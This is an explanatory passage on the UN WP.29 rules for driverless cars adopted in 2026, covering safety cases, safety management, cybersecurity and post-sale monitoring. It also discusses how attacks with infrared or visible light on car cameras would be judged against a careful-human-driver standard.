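On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave their effective date as late July 2026. Some countries must take further steps. Canada, for example, still has to put the rules into its own law, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

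Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 cover cars that drive themselves, including those in which a person must take over on request. A separate text, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), covers assistance systems that a driver has to supervise.

Under the new rules, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and cybersecurity controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, lists testing in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must continue to monitor them and report problems.

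This approach leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer. A report of a WP.29 meeting in March 2026, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A fixed light test would be easier to enforce and allow comparisons between cars, but manufacturers might design their cameras to pass that test and neglect other kinds of light. A safety case can cover a wider range of attacks if the manufacturer includes them and the authority knows enough to notice any that are missing.

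According to Bennett Jones, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. By that standard, a manufacturer would find it hard to excuse a car that failed to obey a road sign because of an infrared attack, since a human driver would see an ordinary sign and obey it. An attack with a powerful visible lamp is less clear-cut because the lamp can dazzle people too, but a careful driver who couldn't see the road would be expected to slow down.
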